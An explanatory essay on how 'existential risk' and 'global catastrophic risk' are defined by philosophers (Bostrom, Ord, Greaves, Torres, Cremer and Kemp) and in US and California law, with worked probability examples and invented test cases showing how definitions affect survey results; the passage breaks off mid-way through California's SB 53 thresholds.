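# Defining Existential Risk: What the Term Covers, Who Uses It How, and What That Does to Surveys

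## The terms and seven test cases

Existential risk is the possibility that some event or process will destroy humanity's long-term future, or most of what would make that future worth having. Such an event is called an existential catastrophe. People who study the subject worry about nuclear war, engineered diseases, asteroid impacts and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. Outside the small literature on the subject, and sometimes within it, people use this term and similar ones ("catastrophic risk", "existential threat") for outcomes ranging from the death of everyone to an accident with a few dozen victims. Two surveys can therefore use the same phrase to describe their results even though they asked about very different things.

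The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its technical sense. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he announced a draft to readers interested in future technologies and mentioned "what I call 'existential risks'". The finished article, *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), applied the name to threats that would either wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Even *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter that criticizes this definition for setting the bar too high, calls the essay foundational. By autumn 2026 the phrase had reached the newspapers. The headline of Common Dreams' *This Is an Emergency* (2026) mentioned "existential warnings" from AI insiders, and that of Free Press Journal's *AI Safety Fears Grow As US Lawmakers Push New Rules* ended with "Existential Risks". Pollsters were asking national samples about the idea in plainer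 words. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

### Risks, probabilities and survey figures

A risk is the possibility that a catastrophe will happen. A house on a flood plain is at risk of flooding every summer, though most summers bring no flood. In everyday speech, people use "risk" for both the possibility and the catastrophe. In Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, the policy adviser Sam Silverman describes politicians realising that "the worst-case scenario is an existential risk to humanity". Silverman presumably meant a catastrophe, since a risk may come to nothing. Mixing the two meanings does no harm in conversation, but it can spoil a survey, because someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand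 and someone who puts it at nine in ten can both answer yes to "Is AI an existential risk?"

Bostrom assesses a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly each would be harmed) and its probability. Scope and intensity describe the catastrophe, and most disagreements over definitions are about them. Probability has a slightly different meaning here than it does for an insurer.

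Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash by counting past crashes, but there are no past human extinctions to count. A probability in this field is therefore a degree of belief, meaning how confident a person is that something will happen, given what that person knows, on a scale from 0 (certain that it won't) to 1 (certain that it will). Bostrom calls this "the best current subjective estimate" and gives the example of the first atomic bomb test, which some people feared would set the atmosphere alight. We now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk of its day because the people deciding whether to go ahead could only use the knowledge they had. On this view, a warning can be reasonable even if the disaster never happens, and two well-informed people can give different probabilities without either of them making an arithmetic mistake.

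In other fields, people can test degrees of belief against outcomes. If a weather forecaster gives many days a 10% chance of rain, it should rain on about one in ten of them. Extinction forecasts can't be checked this way, because extinction can happen at most once and nobody would be left to check them.

In one recent example, the Indian Express article *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction* quotes Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the AI company Anthropic, on the chance that AI kills all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." The word "personally" marks the figure as a degree of belief. The phrase "within the next decade" gives the time horizon, the period in which the outcome must happen to count.

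Horizons are easy to overlook. Hubinger was backing up Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic and had written that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The two statements sound alike, but Coxon's deadline was three or four years away and Hubinger's was ten. (Coxon also gave no number. "Could" is compatible with almost any.)

The time horizon can make a large difference. If the chance of a disaster is *p* in each year, the chance that it happens at some point in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a fixed yearly chance, 10% over ten years is equivalent to a little over 1% a year, about 4% over four years and about 65% over a century. A fixed yearly chance is a poor assumption for a technology that changes every few months, but nobody can convert a ten-year figure into a hundred-year one without some assumption of this kind. A figure with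 no horizon is of little use. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, but he attached no date to it. His figure also covers existential disasters of every kind and cause, whereas Hubinger's covers only the death of all humans through AI.

Slow disasters are also hard to date. Bostrom describes one in which evolutionary competition gradually wears away the things people value, a process that might take a very long time yet be impossible to stop once under way. Suppose it starts in 2040, passes the point of no return in 2090 and finishes in 2900. Forecasters asked whether the catastrophe happened "by 2100" could reasonably answer yes if they count the point of no return, or no if they count the final result, unless the question specifies which to use.

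Some questions put a condition in front. Take nuclear war. Bostrom asks whether an all-out war would really exterminate humankind, and notes that the climatic effects are poorly understood and that survivors might face the collapse of civilisation. That is a different question from whether the war will occur. Suppose someone thinks that there is a 10% chance of such a war this century, and a 2% chance that the war, if it came, would kill everyone. The 2% is a conditional probability: the probability of one thing on the assumption that another happens. Write *W* for the war and *E* for extinction, and read the upright bar as "given". Then

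P(*W* and *E*) = P(*W*) × P(*E* | *W*) = 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002,

or 0.2%. The person has one consistent set of beliefs, and a careless reader could report the chance of extinction through nuclear war as either 2% or 0.2%. With AI, the condition is often that machines reach some very high level of ability. Someone who doubts that they will get there soon can give a high conditional probability of disaster and a low unconditional one.

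Researchers usually want to reduce a group's probability estimates to one number, and two common choices are the median and the mean. The median is the middle answer when the answers are ranked by size, and the mean is their sum divided by how many there are. If five respondents answer 0.1%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 80%, the median is 3% and the mean is about 19%. If the most worried respondent moves from 80% to 95%, the mean rises to about 22% and the median doesn't change. Answers about remote disasters tend to be lopsided in this way, because many people answer close to zero, the lowest possible answer, while a few give much higher numbers. The median is the better guide to what a typical respondent thinks, but the mean gives weight to the worried minority, which may be what a reader wants if that minority is better informed. A headline that reports only "the average" doesn't tell the reader which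 of the two it means, and in this example the mean is about six times the median.

All this assumes that respondents are judging the same outcome, which depends on how the question is worded. Operationalisation is the rule or wording that turns a concept into something a study can measure. Economists, for example, operationalise poverty when they count the households below a certain income. A researcher interested in existential catastrophe might ask about "human extinction" and assume everyone understands it the same way, or might set a threshold, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money, above which an event counts. The researcher could also split the concept into separate questions. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a national poll that asked about several dangers separately. In that poll, 33% of Americans saw a high risk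 of human extinction from the growth of AI, and 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. A single question about "existential risk" would not have shown which of these dangers a respondent had in mind.

The answer options matter too. Quinnipiac University's poll measured concern rather than perceived probability, and people can be very concerned about something unlikely, as a parent can be about a 1% chance of losing a child.

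### Seven cases

A good way to find out what people mean by a word is to ask them which cases it covers. The seven outcomes below are invented, and the facts in each are fixed, including facts about the far future that nobody could know at the time.

1. **Extinction.** Every human being dies.
2. **Near-extinction.** A disaster kills 99.9% of people, which on present numbers leaves about 8 million alive. The survivors and their descendants rebuild civilisation over some thousands of years.
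3. **One in ten.** A pandemic kills about 800 million people in five years. Civilisation recovers.
4. **Lasting tyranny.** One regime rules a healthy world population for ever.
5. **Comfortable dependence.** AI systems take every important decision, and people can never take that power back. They live well.
6. **Replacement.** Humans die out peacefully, and conscious machines flourish.
7. **AI accident.** An accident with an AI system kills 60 people and costs 2 billion dollars.

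The cases treat as settled some things that are uncertain in reality. Bostrom doubts that a collapsed civilisation would be sure to recover, since people have already used up much of the easily reached coal, oil and ore, though he adds that surviving records of modern technology might help. In Near-extinction, however, the rebuilding succeeds. Lasting tyranny assumes a government that never falls, which is unprecedented. Bostrom suggests that advanced surveillance or mind control might make a world government safe from revolt, but the case does not address whether anything could keep one in power for ever. One in ten is easier to imagine, because the Black Death may have killed about the same share of the people then alive.

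The ranking of the cases depends on the criterion. By number of deaths, Extinction and Near-extinction differ by only about 8 million people out of more than 8 billion, and Lasting tyranny and Comfortable dependence rank below the AI accident because neither has to kill anyone. For someone who cares most about whether the damage can be undone, Lasting tyranny is worse than Near-extinction, because the survivors of Near-extinction eventually get their civilisation back, while the subjects of the tyranny never regain their freedom. Comfortable dependence is harder to place, since its people have lost control of their future but may have no complaint about how they live. Replacement and Extinction both leave no humans, but whether they are equally bad depends on whether flourishing machines can carry on what mattered about humanity.

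Ordinary usage does not settle which of the seven cases are existential catastrophes. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* described a Politico poll on whether AI could destroy humanity as being about extinction, while Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* described the same poll as being about the end of human society. A society can end while millions of its people live on, so two ordinary readers of the poll question could disagree about whether Near-extinction counts as destroying humanity.

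## Existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's future

Philosophers who write about existential risk have tried to settle such cases by definition. They start from the idea that the worst disasters are bad mainly because they take away humanity's future. A disaster can do this without killing everyone, or even anyone, so human extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe. The definitions differ beyond this, and some differences that seem minor affect how to classify cases such as a world tyranny with a slight chance of falling.

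### The wording of Bostrom and Ord

Bostrom's 2002 definition covers any risk that could wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or do drastic and permanent damage to what such life could become, which he calls its potential. In a 2013 article, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, he added that the extinction must be "premature" and that the potential in question is for "desirable" development. The philosopher Hilary Greaves writes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) that Bostrom's definition is probably the most cited.

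The philosopher Toby Ord gave a shorter definition in *The precipice* (2020). He defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. Extinction needs no separate mention because an extinct humanity has no potential left. Researchers still use this wording, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) adopts it unchanged.

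The word "premature" in Bostrom's later version matters because humanity will die out eventually whatever it does. Greaves points out that if humanity lasted as long as the laws of thermodynamics allow, its end would not be a catastrophe in any sense that could guide a decision.

When Bostrom and Ord write about humanity's future, they mean more than the future of our biological species. Our descendants might evolve, or alter themselves, until they could no longer interbreed with people like us, and Bostrom sees no reason why that should be a disaster. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a post written for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, quotes Ord's reasons for still putting humans at the centre. Ord thinks that animals matter too, but that humans are the only beings known to respond to moral argument, and so the only ones who can decide to make things better. If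 humans give rise to new kinds of moral agents, Ord's "humanity" includes them. Greaves would add that the life must be sentient, meaning able to feel. Taken literally, "Earth-originating intelligent life" even covers an unrelated intelligent species that evolves long after humans are gone, so Convergence Analysis prefers to speak of humanity or its "descendants".

"Potential" is harder to define. It is roughly what humanity could still achieve, but Ord deliberately leaves open how the set of possible futures determines it, and Convergence Analysis finds no explicit account in Bostrom either. An existential catastrophe therefore need not make anything worse than it is today. Ord argues that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds present civilisation, an event that merely locked in the present state would qualify. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child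 doesn't suffer straight away, but the choice may still have ruined its future.

Bostrom says only that humanity's loss of potential must be "drastic". Ord keeps the threshold vague on purpose, but adds that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". If humanity lost 60% of its potential, the greater part would be gone, but the remaining 40% would be more than "very little". Because Ord requires both, a loss must meet the stricter second condition, and Convergence Analysis suggests writing "the vast majority" into the definition to make that plain. A future half as good as it might have been would then not count as an existential catastrophe.

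Bostrom also requires the loss to be permanent. Ord is slightly less strict and includes a collapse of civilisation that leaves a remote chance of recovery. In his own estimates, he dates slow catastrophes to the point of no return, so a disaster that passes that point in 2090 and ends by 2900 counts as a catastrophe of this century.

### Bostrom's grid and his four classes

Bostrom reached his 2002 definition by sorting risks into a grid, with scope on one side and intensity on the other.

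| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A thief steals your car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

"Terminal" here covers death and any other irreversible harm that radically reduces the victims' chance of living the sort of life they want, such as a life sentence for a person or permanent enslavement for a people. A disaster is endurable, however horrific, if the victims can recover from it or find ways to cope. Bostrom classes a Nazi-style world Reich lasting ten years as endurable, along with a world war fought with conventional weapons. He also excludes a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan from existential risk, though it could be terminal for the cities it hit.

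*Endgame Philosophy* objects to this demotion of suffering on a planetary scale. Bostrom says that an endurable risk may be very serious, but he also calls the worst catastrophes of the past "mere ripples" from the standpoint of humankind as a whole. A reader could understandably take that as a judgement of their importance.

All existential risks fall in one cell of the grid, which Bostrom divided according to what becomes of humanity. In 2002 he called his classes bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. By 2013 he had a more sober set based on technological maturity, which Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, describe as the highest feasible level of "economic productivity and control over nature". In human extinction, people die out before they reach it. In permanent stagnation, they survive but never reach it, because civilisation collapses for good, keeps collapsing, or levels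 off. In flawed realisation, they reach it, but in a form that is bad beyond repair. In subsequent ruination, they reach it with good prospects but later ruin them.

These are classes of outcome, so the same cause can lead to different ones. A nuclear war might kill everyone, or it might leave a few million farmers whose descendants never rebuild. Lasting tyranny, one of the seven test cases, counts as stagnation if the regime freezes technology and as flawed realisation if the regime perfects it.

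In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, the philosopher Phil Torres (2015) criticised the grid itself. Torres was responding to a 2008 version, in which Bostrom had added a fourth level of scope, "transgenerational", above "global". Bostrom added it because ageing eventually kills everyone everywhere and so looks like a global terminal risk, even though humanity carries on. Torres replied that the four levels do not form a single scale, because "personal", "local" and "global" describe an event's reach in space and "transgenerational" describes its reach in time. For example, a mutation in one person's reproductive cells affects one individual now and many descendants later. The bombing of Hiroshima and Superstorm Sandy in New York were both local, but the bombing harmed several generations and the storm harmed one. Torres therefore gave time its own axis, which makes an existential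 catastrophe global in space, transgenerational in time and terminal in intensity. Ageing no longer causes confusion because it affects each generation separately. The change makes the grid more orderly without altering which outcomes Bostrom would call existential.

Torres also raises two deeper objections. In the first, the Problem of Good Extinction, natural selection turns us over millions of years into a wiser, kinder and more intelligent species. *Homo sapiens* has gone extinct, so anyone who equates existential catastrophe with the end of our species has to call this happy outcome a catastrophe. Bostrom's broader term, "intelligent life", avoids this problem but runs into the Problem of Bad Extinction. In this scenario, engineers copy the mind of a religious extremist into a computer, the copy multiplies and becomes superintelligent, and the resulting population slaughters humanity,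 settles the cosmos and lives happily. Torres argues that Bostrom's definition does not count this as an existential catastrophe, because intelligent life from Earth has survived and prospered.

Bostrom could answer that a civilisation of murderous zealots is not a "desirable" development, and Torres grants in a note that the example assumes a transhumanist idea of potential, in which growth and technical mastery are what count. Torres proposes defining the group at risk as our current population or any future population that we care about. This gives the intended answer in both stories, but only because the person applying the definition decides which future populations they care about. Two people who disagree about whether conscious machines matter will therefore still disagree about Replacement.

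### A tyranny that might fall

Torres also objected that "permanent" is too strong, because Bostrom's definition would not cover a disaster that crippled civilisation for a billion years before it recovered. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord raised a different problem, that potential comes in degrees and a disaster can take away most of it while leaving a slight chance of recovery.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, describe two scenarios in which a totalitarian regime takes over the world. In the first, mass surveillance makes rebellion impossible, and thousands of years later a supervolcano ruins agriculture and kills everyone. If existential catastrophe simply means extinction, the catastrophe is the eruption, although most of the damage was done when the regime took power. Bostrom's definition more sensibly dates the catastrophe to the takeover,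 when humanity permanently lost its potential. In the second scenario, humanity keeps a slight chance of escape, and it is unclear whether the takeover meets Bostrom's definition. It seems wrong to deny that the takeover is an existential catastrophe, since people had all the usual reasons to prevent it, but if humanity does escape, the loss was not permanent.

Their solution is to call an event an existential catastrophe if it "causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". "Value" means whatever we care about and want in the world. The expected value of a situation is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome.

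Greaves works with a regime that leaves a chance of escape of about 1%. Let immediate and painless extinction have a value of 0 and a long, free future a value of 100. To keep the sums simple, suppose that the free future was certain before the takeover, and that a future spent under the regime is worth no more than extinction. After the takeover, the expected value is

0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0 = 1,

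so 99% of it has gone. The best future still open to humanity, however, is worth 100, exactly as before. If "potential" means the value of the best future that remains possible, which is one reading that Ord considers, the takeover has left humanity's potential untouched.

Greaves takes this as a reason to reject that reading. Another, more exotic reason is that hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. A quantum fluctuation could in principle restore an extinct humanity, so potential in this sense would never fall. Ord also considers measuring potential by how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could. But many of the feared catastrophes, including tyrannies, are frightening because we don't expect humanity to act well, and this reading assumes it will act well. Greaves concludes that "potential", sensibly understood, just means expected value. Ord's willingness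 to count collapses with a remote chance of recovery as existential catastrophes also suggests this.

The definition still needs a number for "a large fraction". Greaves writes the condition for an event *C* to be an existential catastrophe in roughly this form:

E(V) − E_C(V) > α × [E(V) − E_X(V)].

Here E(V) is the expected value of the future as things stand, E_C(V) is what it would be if *C* happened, E_X(V) is what it would be if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly, and α is the fraction. Value has no natural zero, so the definition uses extinction as the baseline to make a fraction of it meaningful. Greaves suggests that α might be 90%, but says that 50% would also be reasonable.

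The choice of α can determine whether a takeover counts as an existential catastrophe. Suppose that life under the regime is dull and unfree but healthy, and that an endless future under it is worth 40. The expected value after the takeover is then 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 40 = 40.6, a loss of 59.4%. That is an existential catastrophe if α is 50% but not if α is 90%. If life under the regime were so miserable that an endless future under it was worth −10, the expected value would fall to −8.9, and the loss would exceed 100%.

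### Before or after the event, and whose probabilities

Instead of using expected value, which is a forecast, one could call an event an existential catastrophe if it actually causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves considers this definition reasonable but notes that nobody can be sure at the time whether an event meets it. The definition could also make a good deed an existential catastrophe. Helping a stranger across the road very slightly changes who meets whom and which children are born, and a century later one of those children might found a permanent world tyranny. Greaves finds this implication a little strange but fairly harmless, because the helper could not have foreseen the tyranny and refusing to help might equally have led to disaster.

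Judging in advance avoids this oddity but requires probabilities, and it matters which kind. They could be one person's degrees of belief, however unreasonable. They could be evidential probabilities, the degrees of confidence that the available evidence supports. Or they could be objective probabilities, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord intended, which are facts about the world regardless of what anyone knows.

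Greaves tests these options on a hypothetical dictatorship that takes over while a resistance movement reasonably hopes to overthrow it. AI technology has made the regime impossible to overthrow, but only its inner circle knows this, and the public finds out years later. Most people would say the existential catastrophe happened at the takeover. But if it happened when the public's probabilities dropped, it happened on the day they found out. Extinction would then never count as an existential catastrophe, because it leaves nobody whose probabilities could drop.

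So "brings about" has to refer to a comparison between the future as it stands and the future supposing the event occurs, not to a change in someone's opinion over time. There are two ways to make that supposition. Say the public thinks the regime is 20% likely to be unassailable (value 0) and 80% likely to fall (value 100), which gives an expected value of 80. Conditioning on the discovery that the regime is unassailable means treating it as evidence, which should lower the expected value to 0, so the discovery looks like an existential catastrophe. Imaging, which Greaves prefers, means considering what the discovery would cause. Finding out about the regime's defences doesn't create them, so the expected value stays at 80, and the discovery is bad news but not an existential catastrophe.

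If existential catastrophe is defined by objective chances, the takeover counts as one at once, whether or not anyone knows that the regime is permanent. Greaves means the kind of chance President Kennedy had in mind when he put the odds of war in the Cuban Missile Crisis "somewhere between one out of three and even". But the chance of the same event may differ between physics, biology and political science, and someone has to decide which to use. Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities for this reason, but they also have a problem. If everyone has known about a permanent tyranny since 2010, the probabilities of 2023 already take it into account, and supposing that it happened doesn't change them. The obvious fix is to use the probabilities from just before the takeover.

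The expected-value definition is awkward to use in a survey, because respondents who took it seriously would have to estimate the probability of an event that is itself defined by a change in probabilities.

Greaves's preferred definition restores the condition of permanence, so that an existential catastrophe permanently removes a large fraction of humanity's expected value. Without that condition, the definition could include a case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all and then dies, after which life returns to normal. The suffering could lower expected value as much as extinction would, but it would be over by 2200. Nobody seriously expects this, and Greaves excludes it to keep attention on the cases that people do worry about.

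### If humanity escapes

Suppose the regime with the 1% escape route falls after two hundred years and humanity recovers fully. Under Bostrom's definition, the takeover was not an existential catastrophe, because the loss wasn't permanent. The wait-and-see definition gives the same result, because two bad centuries are a small part of a very long future. At the time, an observer could only have said that the takeover was 99% likely to be an existential catastrophe. Ord's verdict is less clear, because he includes losses with a remote chance of recovery, but Greaves reads him as requiring permanence too.

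Cotton-Barratt and Ord still count the takeover as an existential catastrophe after the escape. They call the escape an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that leaves expected value much higher than before. (Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale.) In the example, the takeover lowers expected value from 100 to 1 and the escape raises it back to 100. They call the chance of an existential eucatastrophe "existential hope", and suggest that the origin of life may have been an early example of one.

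If the last chance of escape disappears instead, they count two existential catastrophes, one at the takeover and one when that chance disappears. But in the example, humanity loses only one of the original hundred units of value in the second catastrophe. It qualifies because that unit was all humanity had left, but it is strange to rank so small a loss with the worst events in history.

Greaves, too, describes the takeover and escape as a catastrophe followed by a eucatastrophe. Whether her preferred definition supports this depends on how one reads "permanent". The takeover worsens prospects for every future date, so it qualifies if permanence is judged at that point, whatever happens next. But if permanence is judged after the escape, the loss has been reversed and does not seem to have been permanent.

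### Six cases

The table applies four tests to the first six cases. The lost-potential column follows Bostrom and Ord. The last two columns separate expected value, judged at the time, from the value humanity actually loses.

| Case | Death of all humans | Loss of potential | Loss of expected value | Loss of actual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Near-extinction | No | No | Yes, if recovery looked unlikely | No |
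| One in ten | No | No | No, unless it made a later collapse much likelier | No |
| Lasting tyranny | No | Yes, if it rules out most of what is worth having | Yes, on the same condition, if it looked likely to last | Yes, on the same condition |
| Comfortable dependence | No | Depends on the worth of self-rule | Depends on the worth of self-rule | Depends on the worth of self-rule |
| Replacement | Yes | No, if the machines are humanity's heirs | No, if their flourishing counts | No, if their flourishing counts |

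Suppose a disaster nearly wipes out humanity, but the survivors eventually rebuild. In hindsight, humanity kept its potential. But if the evidence just after the disaster implied a 30% chance of rebuilding, and failure would have been little better than extinction, then at that point about 70% of the expected value of humanity's future had been lost.

Lasting tyranny is a less clear-cut case than it sounds, because its subjects are healthy and we aren't told how much else they have. Ord reserves "unrecoverable dystopia" for a civilisation locked into a form "with little or no value". *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* (Arepo, 2022) quotes a passage in which Ord writes that dystopias must end eventually, but that humanity would then be more likely to fall into extinction or collapse than to recover.

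Comfortable dependence resembles what Ord calls a desired dystopia, a world that people choose, or at least accept, without seeing what is wrong with it. One of his examples is a world whose people replace themselves with machines incapable of feeling. The machines in Replacement are conscious, which avoids that mistake. Most of these philosophers could therefore accept the outcome, though a survey respondent who reads "human extinction" probably could not.

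### The objection that the definitions contain contested values

Several of the verdicts in the table depend on what people value as well as what happens to them. Cremer and Kemp, who worked at research centres on these risks in Oxford and Cambridge, think this disqualifies the definitions as a basis for science. They trace the definitions to a "techno-utopian approach" that combines three beliefs: that there is great value in humans becoming more than human (transhumanism), that a world should be judged by the sum of well-being in it, no matter who has it (total utilitarianism), and that effects on the far future should often decide what we do today (strong longtermism).

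Cremer and Kemp's most telling example is a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for the next billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's classification calls this permanent stagnation and puts it in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone in the near future. Comparing the number of possible lives shows how someone could reach this conclusion. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10^16 future lives if humanity stays on Earth, and Bostrom's figure of 10^38 simulated minds per century if our descendants spread through the nearby universe and turn it into computers. If value is proportional to the number of lives, the entire Earth-bound future is worth one part in 10^22 of a single century of the simulated one, so staying on Earth loses almost all the possible value. Someone who doesn't count merely possible people in this way would find it hard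 to see a billion good years as a catastrophe.

Arepo, a pseudonymous writer who strongly favours adding up well-being in this way, makes a similar complaint. If everyone came to believe that there was no duty to fill the universe with happy people, and so stayed contentedly on Earth until the sun died, that change of mind would count as an existential catastrophe. Arepo thinks a definition shouldn't decide the matter in advance.

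Cremer and Kemp also argue that few people share these values. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. The figure is weak evidence about the rest of humanity, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist premises if asked. They also grant that an unpopular view may be correct, but argue that a field which speaks for all of humanity shouldn't rest on one.

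Ord's reply, in effect, is to leave "potential" open. He thinks humanity should first reduce the risks to a low level, which he calls existential security, and then take its time over a "Long Reflection" on what kind of future it wants. Cremer and Kemp answer that nobody can tell what threatens our potential without some idea of what it is. Ord already treats a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, though people who value equality or freedom above comfort might not. Torres had made the same point with the example of an anarcho-primitivist who thinks humanity will fulfil its potential by going back to hunting and gathering. Cremer and Kemp prefer Bostrom's open commitment to technological maturity in one respect, since readers can see it and reject it. Their republished version (2024) states the objection more bluntly: a definition based on lost value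 "invariably ties the field to a particular group's value system".

They concede to Ord that almost nobody wants to live in a nuclear winter, and that an asteroid strike would destroy many plausibly good futures, whichever of them one prefers. They disagree with him about everything beyond such cases.

A different reply is that each person can fill in "value" for themselves. Greaves doubts that a purely descriptive definition, one without words like "good" or "desirable", would help people who disagree about values. They would agree on which events are existential catastrophes but disagree on how bad those events are, whereas with an evaluative definition they would agree on the badness but disagree on the events. Neither kind seems to her clearly better for discussion. For a survey, though, a descriptive definition has a large advantage, because respondents with different values can still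 give probabilities for the same events.

Human extinction is the obvious candidate for a descriptive definition. Cremer and Kemp propose studying the probability of extinction and of global catastrophes scientifically, and treating the ethics of extinction and the merits of different future societies as separate philosophical questions. They also expect extinction to be the outcome that most people agree is bad, though people give different reasons. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, for instance, objects to the suffering and trauma it could cause, not to the absence of people who would otherwise have been born.

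Even this agreement has limits. Greaves notes that some views in population ethics give no clear reason to regret that future people never exist, that others put so much weight on suffering that an early end to humanity might be welcome, and that a few writers favor human extinction for the sake of animals. A researcher can estimate how likely extinction is without deciding how bad it would be, but must still decide whether humanity's evolved or artificial successors count as survivors.

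Studying only extinction leaves out other ways humanity could lose much of its future. Greaves lists a war or pandemic that permanently reduces humanity to a small population living at subsistence level, a permanent oppressive world government, and a change in climate that greatly lowers the number of people the Earth can support. None of these need make extinction more likely, but an analyst concerned with humanity's whole future has reason to worry about them all.

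The two questions can coexist if people use separate names for them. Cotton-Barratt and Ord favour the wider concept, but still advise writers to say "extinction risk" whenever they mean extinction, because everyone understands that term. Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe includes collapses and tyrannies with billions of survivors, but according to Cremer and Kemp, the media have repeatedly reported it as the chance of human extinction.

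## Global catastrophic risk and its numerical thresholds

"Global catastrophic risk" is the usual name for the possibility of very great harm on a world scale, whether or not humanity recovers. A war that kills hundreds of millions of people is a global catastrophe even if the survivors' descendants rebuild everything. It would not then be an existential catastrophe, which has to take away most of humanity's future. The size of a disaster is easier to quantify than lost potential, and scholars, legislatures and AI companies have chosen very different numerical thresholds.

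### A loose definition with two fixed points

Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) say in *Global Catastrophic Risks* that "global catastrophic risk" has no sharp definition. They use the term for risks that might do "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". They would count an influenza pandemic that killed 10 million people or caused $10 trillion in economic losses, even if it spared some region of the world, but not a major earthquake that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage. They leave the definition vague between these thresholds because they see no need yet for a precise cut-off.

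The two examples differ by a factor of a thousand, and real disasters fall between them. The Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 killed more than 200,000 people in over a dozen countries, and the definition doesn't settle whether it was a global catastrophe.

Even disasters above the upper figure are fairly common in history. Bostrom and Cirkovic's partial list includes the Black Death, the Spanish flu, both world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward. Humanity as a whole recovered from all of them. Bostrom and Cirkovic add that the length of the list depends on how one separates misfortunes and chronic conditions from each other. This is difficult because the definition has no time window. Road crashes, for example, kill more than a million people a year, or over 10 million in a decade, and those deaths could be counted as one slow catastrophe or as millions of small accidents.

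Loose bounds tend to become strict thresholds when other people use them. Baum (2009), reviewing the book for the journal *Risk Analysis*, described global catastrophes as events that cause roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, or more. That reading excludes a famine with 3 million deaths, which the book's looser bounds left undecided.

### Overlap with existential risk

Bostrom and Cirkovic treat existential risks as an especially severe subset of global catastrophic risks. Existential risks fit within the larger category because they define it to include damage to well-being of any kind. They name worldwide tyranny as a possible global catastrophe, so lasting tyranny can belong to both categories even if it kills no one.

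When global catastrophic risk is defined by deaths or dollar losses instead of harm to well-being, neither it nor existential risk contains the other. "Lasting tyranny" and "Comfortable dependence" can both count as existential catastrophes, but they need not kill anyone and so need not meet any death threshold. In "One in ten", 800 million people die, which is 80 times Bostrom and Cirkovic's upper figure, but civilisation recovers, so the event is a global catastrophe and not an existential one.

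Even the looser definition fits comfortable dependence poorly, because it is hard to say what damage the people living in it have suffered. Bostrom and Cirkovic could answer that damage includes falling short of what would otherwise have been possible, which is how they word the existential part of their scheme. But an analyst would then have to measure benefits that nobody ever had, which removes the main practical advantage of counting harm.

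### The federal definitions of 2022

The United States Congress defined both global catastrophic risk and existential risk in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* now contains the definitions, including that of existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Because this definition is limited to extinction, it covers Replacement, even if the machines do well, but not Lasting tyranny or Comfortable dependence.

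The same statute defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The definition sets no numerical threshold and does not specify whether civilisation must be able to recover, though a civilisation that has been set back presumably can. According to the summary in ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), the Senate bill had "harm, set back, or destroy". The enacted definition omits "destroy", which probably makes little difference, since anything that destroys civilisation also harms it significantly.

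The statute also has a third term, "global catastrophic and existential threats", which is broader than the other two combined. It covers threats that may lead to the systemic failure of critical infrastructure, which American law defines as infrastructure vital to the United States. A collapse of the American power grid could therefore count as a "global" threat even if the rest of the world still had power.

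This looseness does limited damage, because the Act mainly requires the government to study the subject and doesn't fine anyone for misjudging whether something would set back civilisation. The Secretary of Homeland Security must help coordinate an assessment and report to Congress every ten years. Pielke (2024) says in *Global Existential Risks* that the first assessment was published at about the end of October 2024.

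### California and New York

State laws on AI companies do carry penalties, and they use much smaller numbers. California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It applies to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In the enacted text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will play a substantial part in an incident in which

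- more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or
- property damage and losses exceed $1 billion.

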